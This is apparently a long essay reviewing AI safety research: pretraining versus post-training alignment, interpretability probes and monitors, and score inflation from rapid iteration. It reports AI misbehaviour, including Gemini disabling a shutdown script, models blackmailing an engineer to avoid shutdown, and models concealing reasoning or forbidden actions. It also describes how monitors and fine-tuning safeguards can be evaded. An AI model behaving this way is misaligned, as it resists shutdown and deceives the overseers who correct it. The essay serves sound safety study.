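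A crude filter may also be good enough. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering with a keyword list was enough to bring scores on one test of hazardous knowledge down to chance. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier works if a team lowers the threshold for removing text and has enough computing power to make up for the text it loses. Precision matters more to a lab that wants to keep advanced biology in its training data, and such a lab would gain most from faster feedback.

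Researchers have started looking for ways to get that feedback without repeating pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a version of gradient masking to models that are already pretrained. It uses mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised components called experts. Further training changes only the experts and the routers that choose between them. Of the experts, hazardous text changes only a few designated ones and ordinary text changes only the others, so hazardous knowledge collects in experts that a developer can then remove. If the removal proved as durable as filtering, a team could correct a mistake by repeating only this further training.

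## Does shaping behaviour during pretraining work better than doing it afterwards?

Crowding out does harm only if the techniques that labs neglect would have worked better than the ones they use. For removing hazardous knowledge, there is good evidence that they would, at least in open-weight models, because filtering the pretraining data resists tampering for much longer than safeguards added later. The evidence about behaviour is less clear. Labs want models that don't deceive people, seek power or help with attacks, and they train for this mostly after pretraining. Alignment pretraining starts earlier, by adding or choosing pretraining text so that the base model already tends towards the desired behaviour.

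### Why the base model might matter

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about models that deceive their developers. When a prompt casts a base model as an AI assistant, the model may continue the text as those sources usually do. Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" to mean the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a role.

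Post-training examples can't cover every situation, and a model may fall back on its prior in the situations they leave out. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) lists this as one of several possible reasons unwanted behaviour survives attempts to remove it. The post also describes the persona selection model, a theory that training settles on whatever kind of assistant is consistent with all the data so far. If the theory is right, a little late training could change a lot, provided pretraining has already taught the model about the right kind of assistant.

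Tuned models may also drift back towards their pretrained behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. Their argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well, so compression measures how well the model fits the data. They consider a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset, and a little further training on something else. The further training makes the model fit both of the original datasets less well, but at very different rates. Up to a constant factor:

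rate of decline on alignment data = k × rate of decline on pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens for pretraining and 4 billion for fine-tuning, which would make k about 140.

To test for this, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe than the others. The initial decline was steeper in larger models (across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

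These results show that post-training is fragile, but none of the experiments changed the pretraining text, so whether changing it would work better remains untested. The theorem also assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, while real training goes through them in order. Ji and colleagues describe cleaning the pretraining data as effective but "not cost-effective".

Tice and colleagues looked for the same drift by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' rates of misaligned behaviour stayed roughly where they were after post-training. The extra training was harmless, though, whereas Ji and colleagues trained their models on the opposite of what the models had just learned. So elasticity may matter mainly when somebody is trying to undo a safeguard.

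### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of alignment pretraining. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

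For 2,671 of the questions, other models wrote thousands of documents each about an AI in a similar situation, as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and fiction. The AI makes the aligned choice in one set of documents and the misaligned choice in the other. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they served as a held-out evaluation. Tice and colleagues then pretrained models on text in which one of the two sets made up about 1%, and compared them with a model trained on ordinary text and one trained on text with most discussion of AI removed.

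The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns cover the questions with matching documents. For the final column, the prompt told the model it was a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

| Pretraining text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training | After post-training, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
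| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Removing bad examples as well lowered the final figure only from 9% to 7%, so a lab could get most of the benefit without a filter.

The documents also worked when added late in training. A model trained on them only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base-model training, chose the misaligned action 14% of the time with the prompt and 24% without it, about four-fifths and half of the full improvement, respectively. Adding the documents after midtraining, with one billion extra tokens of training, gave 9% and 15%, almost as good as including them from the start. By the earlier estimate of chip-hours per token, that extra training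 would take under 40 chip-hours, compared with about 20,000 for a full run. The technique may therefore not need the slow experiments that would discourage labs from using it.

Capability fell slightly. The average score on seven standard tests dropped from 49% to 45% with documents added throughout, and to 47% with documents added late. Some scores fell further, such as from 85% to 74% on easy science questions. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much of the decline was due to chance.

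It is less clear how far the good behaviour extends. When the team trained models on stories instead, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, the models improved much less. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the main documents may have worked so well because they resembled the test questions. The results on held-out questions partly ease this concern, but those questions also came from writing about AI safety. On personality tests, post-training removed most of the differences between the models. All of the tests were simple, because models of this size can't carry out the long tasks in which a capable agent might cause harm.

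The comparison with post-training was also uneven. The pretraining documents covered deception, power-seeking and other behaviour that the test measured, while the safety examples in post-training mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests. A fairer test would have turned the situations in the pretraining documents into conversations and used them to fine-tune the model pretrained on ordinary text. Repeating SFT takes less than 1% of the compute of a full run, so the compute needed for pretraining can't explain why this test is missing.

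### Teaching refusal during pretraining

Other researchers have tried to make base models less toxic or less willing to help with harmful requests. An early example is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), in which Korbak, Shi and colleagues built people's preferences into pretraining itself. Their models had only about 100 million parameters but were less toxic than fine-tuned ones, according to Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*

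Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined four changes:

1. A classifier sorted web text into safe and unsafe.
2. A language model rewrote unsafe passages to keep the information but explain the danger.
3. Some of the worst material became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and says why.
4. A special tag marked unsafe text, so that software could later steer the model away from anything it was likely to tag.

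In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of attacks on standard safety tests fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss of performance on general tasks.

An outside test by Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Beyond Safe Data*, was less favourable to Maini and colleagues' model. The model refused nearly all direct requests, but so did an ordinary model with standard safety training. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, both gave unsafe answers more than 75% of the time. Steering with the tags reduced the rate for Maini and colleagues' model only to somewhat above 60%.

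Sam and colleagues tested when to introduce such changes. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the rewritten passages, refusals and tags at 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. Another model saw only safe text throughout. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models, and the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. When software used the tags to steer the model, starting from the beginning was usually better.

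Models that started on the safety material earlier also saw more of it, but seeing more did not consistently make a model safer, so timing itself seems to matter. This makes these methods harder to develop, because testing each start time requires its own pretraining run and the best start time depends on how the lab will later generate text.

Li, Tang and colleagues propose a method called Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split the pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each one. The text ends after an unsafe verdict. A model trained this way learns to judge its own writing as it goes and to stop if it produces something harmful. The fine-tuning examples follow the same format.

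The method addresses a weakness of filtering. The team demonstrated this weakness with a small model and an invented world of drugs and their effects. They classed statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. They classed statements that started from the harm and named a drug that causes it as unsafe. The team removed all the unsafe statements from pretraining, but the model could still infer them from the safe ones. After fine-tuning on harmless data, it answered 43% of harmful requests. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome almost eliminated these answers, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. With safety reflections, the model answered 2% of harmful requests and 75% of safe questions correctly.

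The team then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real text. They also trained a version that learned to reflect only in post-training, which makes this one of the few studies to test the same technique early and late. The version with reflections in both stages recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the late-only version, though it raised slightly more false alarms. It also took longer to stop reflecting when attackers fine-tuned it. This is good evidence that starting early adds something, but the early version also had far more training, since it saw verdicts on 100 billion tokens of text and the late-only version saw them only on its fine-tuning examples.

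The protection also depends on the developer controlling how the model is fine-tuned. The team assumed that attackers could fine-tune the model only through the developer's service, which mixed in a few of the model's original fine-tuning examples and prompted it to reflect. Harmful fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers to only 7% under those conditions, but to 79.5% without them, as with an open-weight model.

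### Evidence for later training

Some results suggest that a worse-behaved base model can become a better assistant. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model pretrained on misaligned examples behaved the worst of the four before post-training. Afterwards, it chose the misaligned action 21% of the time with the prompt, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The misaligned examples had this benefit only when they ran throughout pretraining. When they came in midtraining or later, the rate after post-training was 42% to 43%, higher than for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

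Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer a possible explanation. Researchers often treat a concept inside a model as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A model has to represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and pushing on one also moves others. If v₁, v₂ and so on are directions of length one, the entanglement of concept i is:

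entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

An entanglement of zero means a team could change the concept without affecting anything else. In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled as the training data included more examples of it. A model trained on very little toxic text may therefore have no clear internal representation of toxicity for later training to suppress.

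To test this on real text, Li, Chen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The table compares two of the mixtures on a standard test scored from 0 to 100, where higher means more toxic.

| Method applied after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
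| SFT | 39 | 38 |
| DPO | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36 | 16 |

The toxic text made the base model worse but the finished model better, although the difference was very small after SFT. With steering, the benefit began to shrink once 4chan text passed 10% of the data.

This is evidence against the assumption that cleaner pretraining data makes a safer model. Pretraining still matters, since the improvement came from changing the pretraining data, but the base model's behaviour can be a misleading proxy for the final model's. A lab that tested only its base models would have rejected the mixture that worked best.

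Alignment pretraining also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues gave their four models a small amount of fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All four began giving extreme answers to unrelated questions, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Even the model that had trained on billions of tokens about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

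A model can also reach low rates of misaligned answers on the test that Tice and colleagues designed without special pretraining documents. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size with no reported alignment pretraining, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, compared with 9% for their best unfiltered model. On the held-out questions, the rates were 4% and 7%. OLMo 2 was more capable and differed in both data and post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of its lower rates.

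Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) provides the best evidence from production models. It compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had been through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with versions made by giving the same base models only Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly in ethical dilemmas, in refusing harmful and harmless requests, in cheating on a programming task, and on 50,000 prompts from real users.

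The researchers concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene, and SFT allows quick experiments. But both versions of each model had the same pretraining, so the study can't show how much pretraining contributed. The researchers credit the combination of pretraining and SFT, and they don't extend the finding to other companies' models.

SFT turned out to be harder to fix than this suggests. Google DeepMind found that deleting the fine-tuning examples that show bad behaviour, the obvious quick remedy, often fails. The team studied three odd traits of Gemini: it sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, it blackmailed people in a contrived test, and it expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong.

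To find the source, the researchers fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from an open dataset and varied which model had written the answers. The date confusion and the blackmail appeared with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with the dataset's original answers, which other companies' models had written. Prompts that led to role-play, about 5% of the total, accounted for much of the blackmail, and prompts that led to a mention of dates, about 7%, accounted for much of the date confusion. Deleting these examples from the Gemini data had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to the same prompts with the other models' answers removed the behaviour.

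So pretraining had not made either trait permanent, and a team could correct both with cheap experiments once it knew that replacement worked and deletion didn't. The distress, by contrast, didn't depend much on who had written the answers. It seemed to come partly from the base model, since Gemini's base model showed more distress than Olmo's after fine-tuning on the same data. Even within one company's models, then, some problems seem to start in fine-tuning and others at least partly in pretraining.

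### The missing comparison

No published study has put equal effort into early and late methods on a frontier model. In such a study, two teams with equal staff and computing power would try to instil the same behaviour, one by changing the pretraining text and the other by changing only post-training. The finished models would be compared on tests that neither team had seen, and again after someone had tried to undo the safeguards. The studies that support early methods are much smaller. The largest models they trained had 6.9 billion parameters, and none went through the long reinforcement learning that leading labs now use.

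Trends in smaller models point in opposite directions, so it is hard to extrapolate the result from them. Ji and colleagues found that larger models returned more quickly to their pretrained behaviour, which suggests that pretraining will matter more at the frontier. Li, Tang and colleagues tested safety reflections in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. As the models grew, those that learned to reflect only in post-training got better at recognising unsafe text and narrowed the gap with those that learned during pretraining, which suggests that pretraining will matter less. Both studies used models far smaller than the ones labs deploy.

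Slow iteration helps explain why the evidence is so thin. Tice and colleagues used most of their compute for pretraining, so they trained one copy of each model and kept post-training simple. They describe their method as a "minimum-viable implementation". RLHF had already been tested on a 175-billion-parameter model by 2022, and labs have refined it ever since, so a comparison between the two today partly reflects RLHF's extra years of development. If pretraining methods look unconvincing, this may be due to the same slow experiments that keep labs from adopting them.

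But that is only a reason not to count the weak evidence against shaping behaviour during pretraining. A method that would never work at scale would have equally little evidence behind it, and labs may have run larger tests that they haven't published. Some of the missing tests would also need few resources, such as fine-tuning the models that Tice and colleagues released.

Both Tice and colleagues and Li, Tang and colleagues got their best results in finished models by combining the two approaches, shaping behaviour in pretraining and then applying post-training. If this holds for larger models, labs that rely on post-training alone are making their models less safe than they could be, though nobody yet knows by how much. Labs may be able to find out without a new pretraining run, by further training a base model they already have, because documents added at the very end of base-model training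 worked nearly as well as documents added throughout. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to study this kind of training.

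## Which interpretability tools reached production, and why those?

Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to find out why it behaves as it does. Most of their tools work on a finished model, so a team can build, try and discard a tool without repeating pretraining or changing the model. This makes interpretability a useful test of the speed hypothesis. The tools differ greatly in how long researchers need to find out whether they are useful, and neither the cost of pretraining nor the fear of spoiling a run can explain why labs use some of them and not others.

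### Three ways to read a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations. They collect examples with and without the thing they want to detect, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and run the model on all of them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns one weight for each number in the activation. If xⱼ is the activation for token j in a text of n tokens, w is the list of weights and b is a constant, then:

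score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b

Training adjusts w and b so that examples of the target score high and other examples score low. The team then chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A probe takes very little extra compute to run because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The team can also test it quickly by counting its mistakes on labelled examples kept out of training, although it detects only what somebody thought to label.

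A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, and researchers hoped it would reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Concepts overlap inside a model, so each number in an activation plays a part in many of them. An SAE converts the activation x into a much longer list, f, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = Df + d

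ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W, c, D and d are learned, and each entry of f, called a feature, corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. In the standard version, training minimises the average of:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second penalises it for using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of D have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and work out what it seems to represent. The loss does not measure whether the features are useful.

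The newest of the three kinds translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe Anthropic's version. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser V, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to reduce the error:

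loss = ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

A description that lets the reconstructor recover the activation must contain information about it. Training doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, but in tests on three Claude models the descriptions became more informative during training. These tools take far more computing to build than a probe because they require reinforcement learning on two language models, but anyone can read their output immediately. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer they come from, so an auditor should look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means.

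### Why Google DeepMind gave up on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It managed to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but came to think that this had taught it little. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that nobody knew what a lower error meant in practice, or how low it had to be before an SAE became useful.

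SAE researchers therefore already had a measurement they could repeat and improve, but they lacked one that tracked usefulness. This is a problem for a simple version of the speed hypothesis, in which more rounds of iteration always make a technique better.

The team learned more when it tested SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. The team published its negative results in 2025 and cut back its work on SAEs. It still considers them powerful for discovering the unexpected, such as a model's internal record of whether it knows anything about a person or place. Nanda and colleagues also cite one study in which SAEs did better than other classifiers at detecting personal data, though not when all the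 text was in English.

In December 2025 the team announced a broader change. It had given up on explaining everything a network computes, known as complete reverse-engineering, and would choose projects that promised progress on important safety problems. Each project needs a measurable task that stands in for the long-term goal. The team aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise. It advises others who want more time to set a new deadline and extend only once.

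Nanda and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Researchers can easily fool themselves without an objective test. Complete reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach, while partial understanding had already proved useful. AI had also advanced enough for researchers to study some once-hypothetical safety problems in real models. The team says Google did not press them to prove their commercial worth.

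The new approach favours simple methods, some of which don't involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Elaborate internal analysis of such a large model would have taken a lot of resources, so the team started by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about which of two conflicting instructions came first. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

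Practicality matters even more for tools that have to run in a product. Every extra component adds code, settings to tune and places for bugs. Nanda and colleagues warn, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." Labs therefore have a reason to adopt simple tools that has little to do with how quickly researchers can test them.

### Probes in Gemini

The clearest example of interpretability in production also comes from Google. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This research informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. A language model can also detect these requests, but having a model comparable to Gemini read every request could double the cost of the service.

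Ordinary probes failed on very long prompts. The linear probe averages its scores over the whole text, so one harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. It missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Using the highest score instead of the average caused false alarms, and one such design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team chose a design that averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest of those averages. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

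Kramár and colleagues compared monitors by combining each monitor's mistakes on nine kinds of test data into one weighted error rate. A false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid disturbing other users.

| Monitor | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify requests | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to classify requests | 2.21% |
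| More complex probe, trained on long prompts too | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, trained on short prompts only | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, instructed to classify requests | 3.71% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as the best language models at less than a ten-thousandth of their running cost, but it makes too many errors to be used alone. It caught about 91% of straightforward attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, it would raise about 77 false alarms for every attack it caught. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Disguised attacks were harder to catch, and the team says its methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to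 them.

The project also shows how much a team can try when each experiment takes little compute. The team trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best version, whereas Tice and colleagues could train each of their pretrained models only once. The team also used an automated system, AlphaEvolve, to search for new designs, and one of these did about as well as the selected probe. But improving the design helped more than repeating the training. Choosing the best of the 100 versions reduced the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while replacing the linear probe with the best design, which was built to handle long prompts, reduced the error of a typical version from 6.4% to 2.5%.

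Kramár and colleagues also avoided training on long prompts, preferring designs that needed only short ones. Training on long prompts was slower and cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory, and it would have made the automated search much more expensive. The resulting probe had a slightly lower error, but the difference could be due to chance. The speed hypothesis predicts this choice, but ordinary thrift would also explain it, since the slower method offered so little benefit.

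Google wanted probes in the first place because they cost less to run than language models that follow written instructions, as the safety-tax explanation predicts. Iteration speed does not explain the choice, because a team can change one of those models even faster by editing its instructions. The best of them were also slightly more accurate than probes. Anthropic's newer constitutional classifiers include a component that reads Claude's internal activity, which Anthropic added for the same reason.

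### What Anthropic uses, and why it changed direction

Anthropic has used more complex tools to examine its models before release. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how researchers trained an SAE on one of the model's middle layers and looked for features that had influenced its behaviour. Some of the features seemed to represent strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. SAEs are still used for this kind of investigation, which suits them because a researcher can treat an unexpected feature as a lead and then check it.

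Anthropic used its activity-to-text tool for similar work before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The tool helped diagnose unwanted behaviour and showed that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

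On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed over the past year. It had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that explaining networks fully has proved difficult, while translating their internal activity into text is proving tractable.

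Most of Lindsey's reasons are about new safety problems. Labs can often catch bad behaviour by reading what a model writes as it reasons, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs to find out what the models were "thinking" and explain it to the public. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

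Anthropic now runs production monitors based on activity-to-text tools, according to Lindsey, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can still be useful even if some of its descriptions are wrong. Stanley, in *Anthropic’s Activation Oracles*, argues that monitoring needs a signal that is informative, reasonably stable and connected to some action, such as sending a case for review. A scientific explanation has to meet a higher standard, because it should describe what caused the behaviour.

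These tools reached production even though they require far more training than probes and checking their output takes human judgement. This counts against the idea that labs adopt only what is quickest to build. Their development may not have depended on short deadlines either. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey, a co-author of the paper on Anthropic's tool, prefers to explore a puzzling behaviour freely and finds measurable tasks most useful as a final check. But unlike the older agenda, the tools gave researchers something to use long before anyone could fully explain a model.

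### The case for patience

Some researchers think both labs are giving up too soon. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical value of their theories before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Under a two-week limit, researchers might never start on a problem that takes years to show results.

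*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the new agenda, argues that interpretability takes more work than methods that only observe a model's inputs and outputs. If labs keep only the interpretability tools that beat those methods on a set task, they select for performance on the task rather than for understanding. The critique's example is activity-to-text tools, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the tool may invent the thoughts an auditor hopes to find.

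Nanda and colleagues concede much of this. They say it "might be true" that undirected research produces the most important breakthroughs, and want part of the field to continue it. They also warn that a team can improve its score on a task without solving the real problem. For example, a lie detector might learn to recognise only models that openly write about lying. They reply that interpretability researchers already favour work that satisfies their curiosity, and that many spend too long on ideas that lead nowhere. A team can also stay with a hard problem for years while trying a new approach every few weeks. They accept that some research, such as designing new model architectures, needs longer.

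Nanda is more pessimistic about full explanation than this reply suggests. In a summary of their interview for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. If he is right, giving the research more time would not produce that understanding.

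The best evidence against that pessimism comes from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field turned to SAEs because it misread its early results. Researchers had found single neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together to save space, and that they would have to untangle the concepts before studying them. SAEs were supposed to do this.

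Cammarata revisited the image model behind much of this evidence. Early researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. When he added later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer made sense. He also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of the units he examined have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, OpenAI's automated study of an older language model found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata's percentages are preliminary, and they depend on how one distinguishes one function from two.

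If Cammarata is right, the failure of SAEs is little evidence about whether people can understand neural networks, because SAEs were solving a problem that mostly didn't exist. But knowing what individual neurons respond to is not yet enough to predict what a model will do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that a good explanation should predict behaviour in new situations better than reading the prompt does. They propose tests on nonsense text, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Understanding that passed these tests could also help with safety, but the neuron studies have not yet shown this.

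### Crowding out or learning from failure?

Interpretability is closer to a documented case of crowding out than human feedback, constitutions or data filtering are. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had teams working towards fully explaining models, and both labs said publicly that they had moved much of that effort to work with earlier benefits. The newer work therefore fairly clearly took staff time from the older agenda, but there is no evidence that the older agenda would have produced something better.

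There is good evidence that Google DeepMind was learning from failure in its work on SAEs. It spent most of a year on them, then compared them with simpler methods on the same tasks, where they mostly did worse. Like Anthropic, it kept using them for the kind of discovery they do well. A team that only wanted quick results could have kept working on reconstruction error, which was already falling steadily.

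It is harder to judge whether the labs were right to move away from full explanation, since SAEs were only one route to it. Cammarata's account suggests that the field made its biggest mistake well before it adopted short deadlines. In 2019, he and a colleague found the best-known example of a network spreading one concept across unrelated neurons, and he knows of no second published example of the right kind. Researchers built on that one example for years. If they had tested it sooner, they might have spent less time on SAEs and more on the networks themselves, so quicker checks could have helped the slower agenda of full explanation here.

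Anthropic's change also has more to do with urgency than with iteration speed. A project that produces useful results in 18 months can still involve slow experiments, and Lindsey's team moved towards problems that Anthropic already has, such as explaining why its models attacked real systems. Faster experiments on full explanation would not have made those problems less pressing, but they might have made it easier to justify keeping more people on the older agenda, because the team would have had more results.

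## Do quick experiments favour techniques that only look effective?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced the reconstruction error of its sparse autoencoders without learning whether the autoencoders had become more useful. Safety training carries a similar risk, because quick iteration improves whatever the team measures. If the measure is poor, a technique can score better every week while the model behaves no better in use. Labs that favour quick techniques might then be choosing the ones that are best at passing tests.

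### How repeated testing inflates a score

Luck accounts for some of the inflation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of 300 test scenarios. The standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 300), or 2.4 percentage points. If a team tries 50 changes that do nothing, the luckiest will on average score about 5 points better than the true rate, and the team will think it has cut misbehaviour to 17%. With three useless changes, the luckiest will look only about 2 points better. A lab that compared one technique after 50 rounds of changes with another after three would therefore overrate the first by more, even if neither worked.

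Testing the winner again on new scenarios of the same kind would expose this mistake. It would not expose a change that really does raise the score, but only on that kind of test. The improvement a team measures has three parts:

measured improvement = g + t + e

The team sees only the total improvement on the test, g + t + e, where g is the improvement in the model's behaviour generally, t is the extra improvement that appears only on this kind of test, and e is luck. Suppose g and t vary independently and equally from one change to the next, both follow a bell curve, and the test is large enough to make e negligible. Then about half of the improvement from the best-scoring change will be t, so a 10-point gain on the test would mean a gain of about 5 points in use.

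More rounds still help in this example, because half of any gain in the score reflects better behaviour. But the gap between the score and the behaviour also grows, which matters if the lab uses the same score to decide whether the model is safe to release. Further rounds can also stop helping. When Anthropic trained assistants against one reward model and checked them with another in 2022, the two models' scores agreed at first but diverged as training continued.

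The usual safeguard is a held-out evaluation, which the team uses neither for training nor for choosing between versions. It should be different enough to reveal when a technique only looks effective. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents try to correct known faults in models by raising the score on one benchmark. The held-out benchmark has to test for the same fault in different circumstances. For power-seeking, it uses games that the agents did not work on. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, it moves to a setting where the model acts as an agent. Another model then invents new situations and audits the result. Such checks will matter more as labs automate research, because agents can run far more rounds of experiments than people can.

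### How Anthropic trained Claude not to blackmail

The best-documented example of this problem in production models comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company published tests in which models from several developers faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this behaviour in Claude.

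They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without the tools an agent uses. When Claude acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

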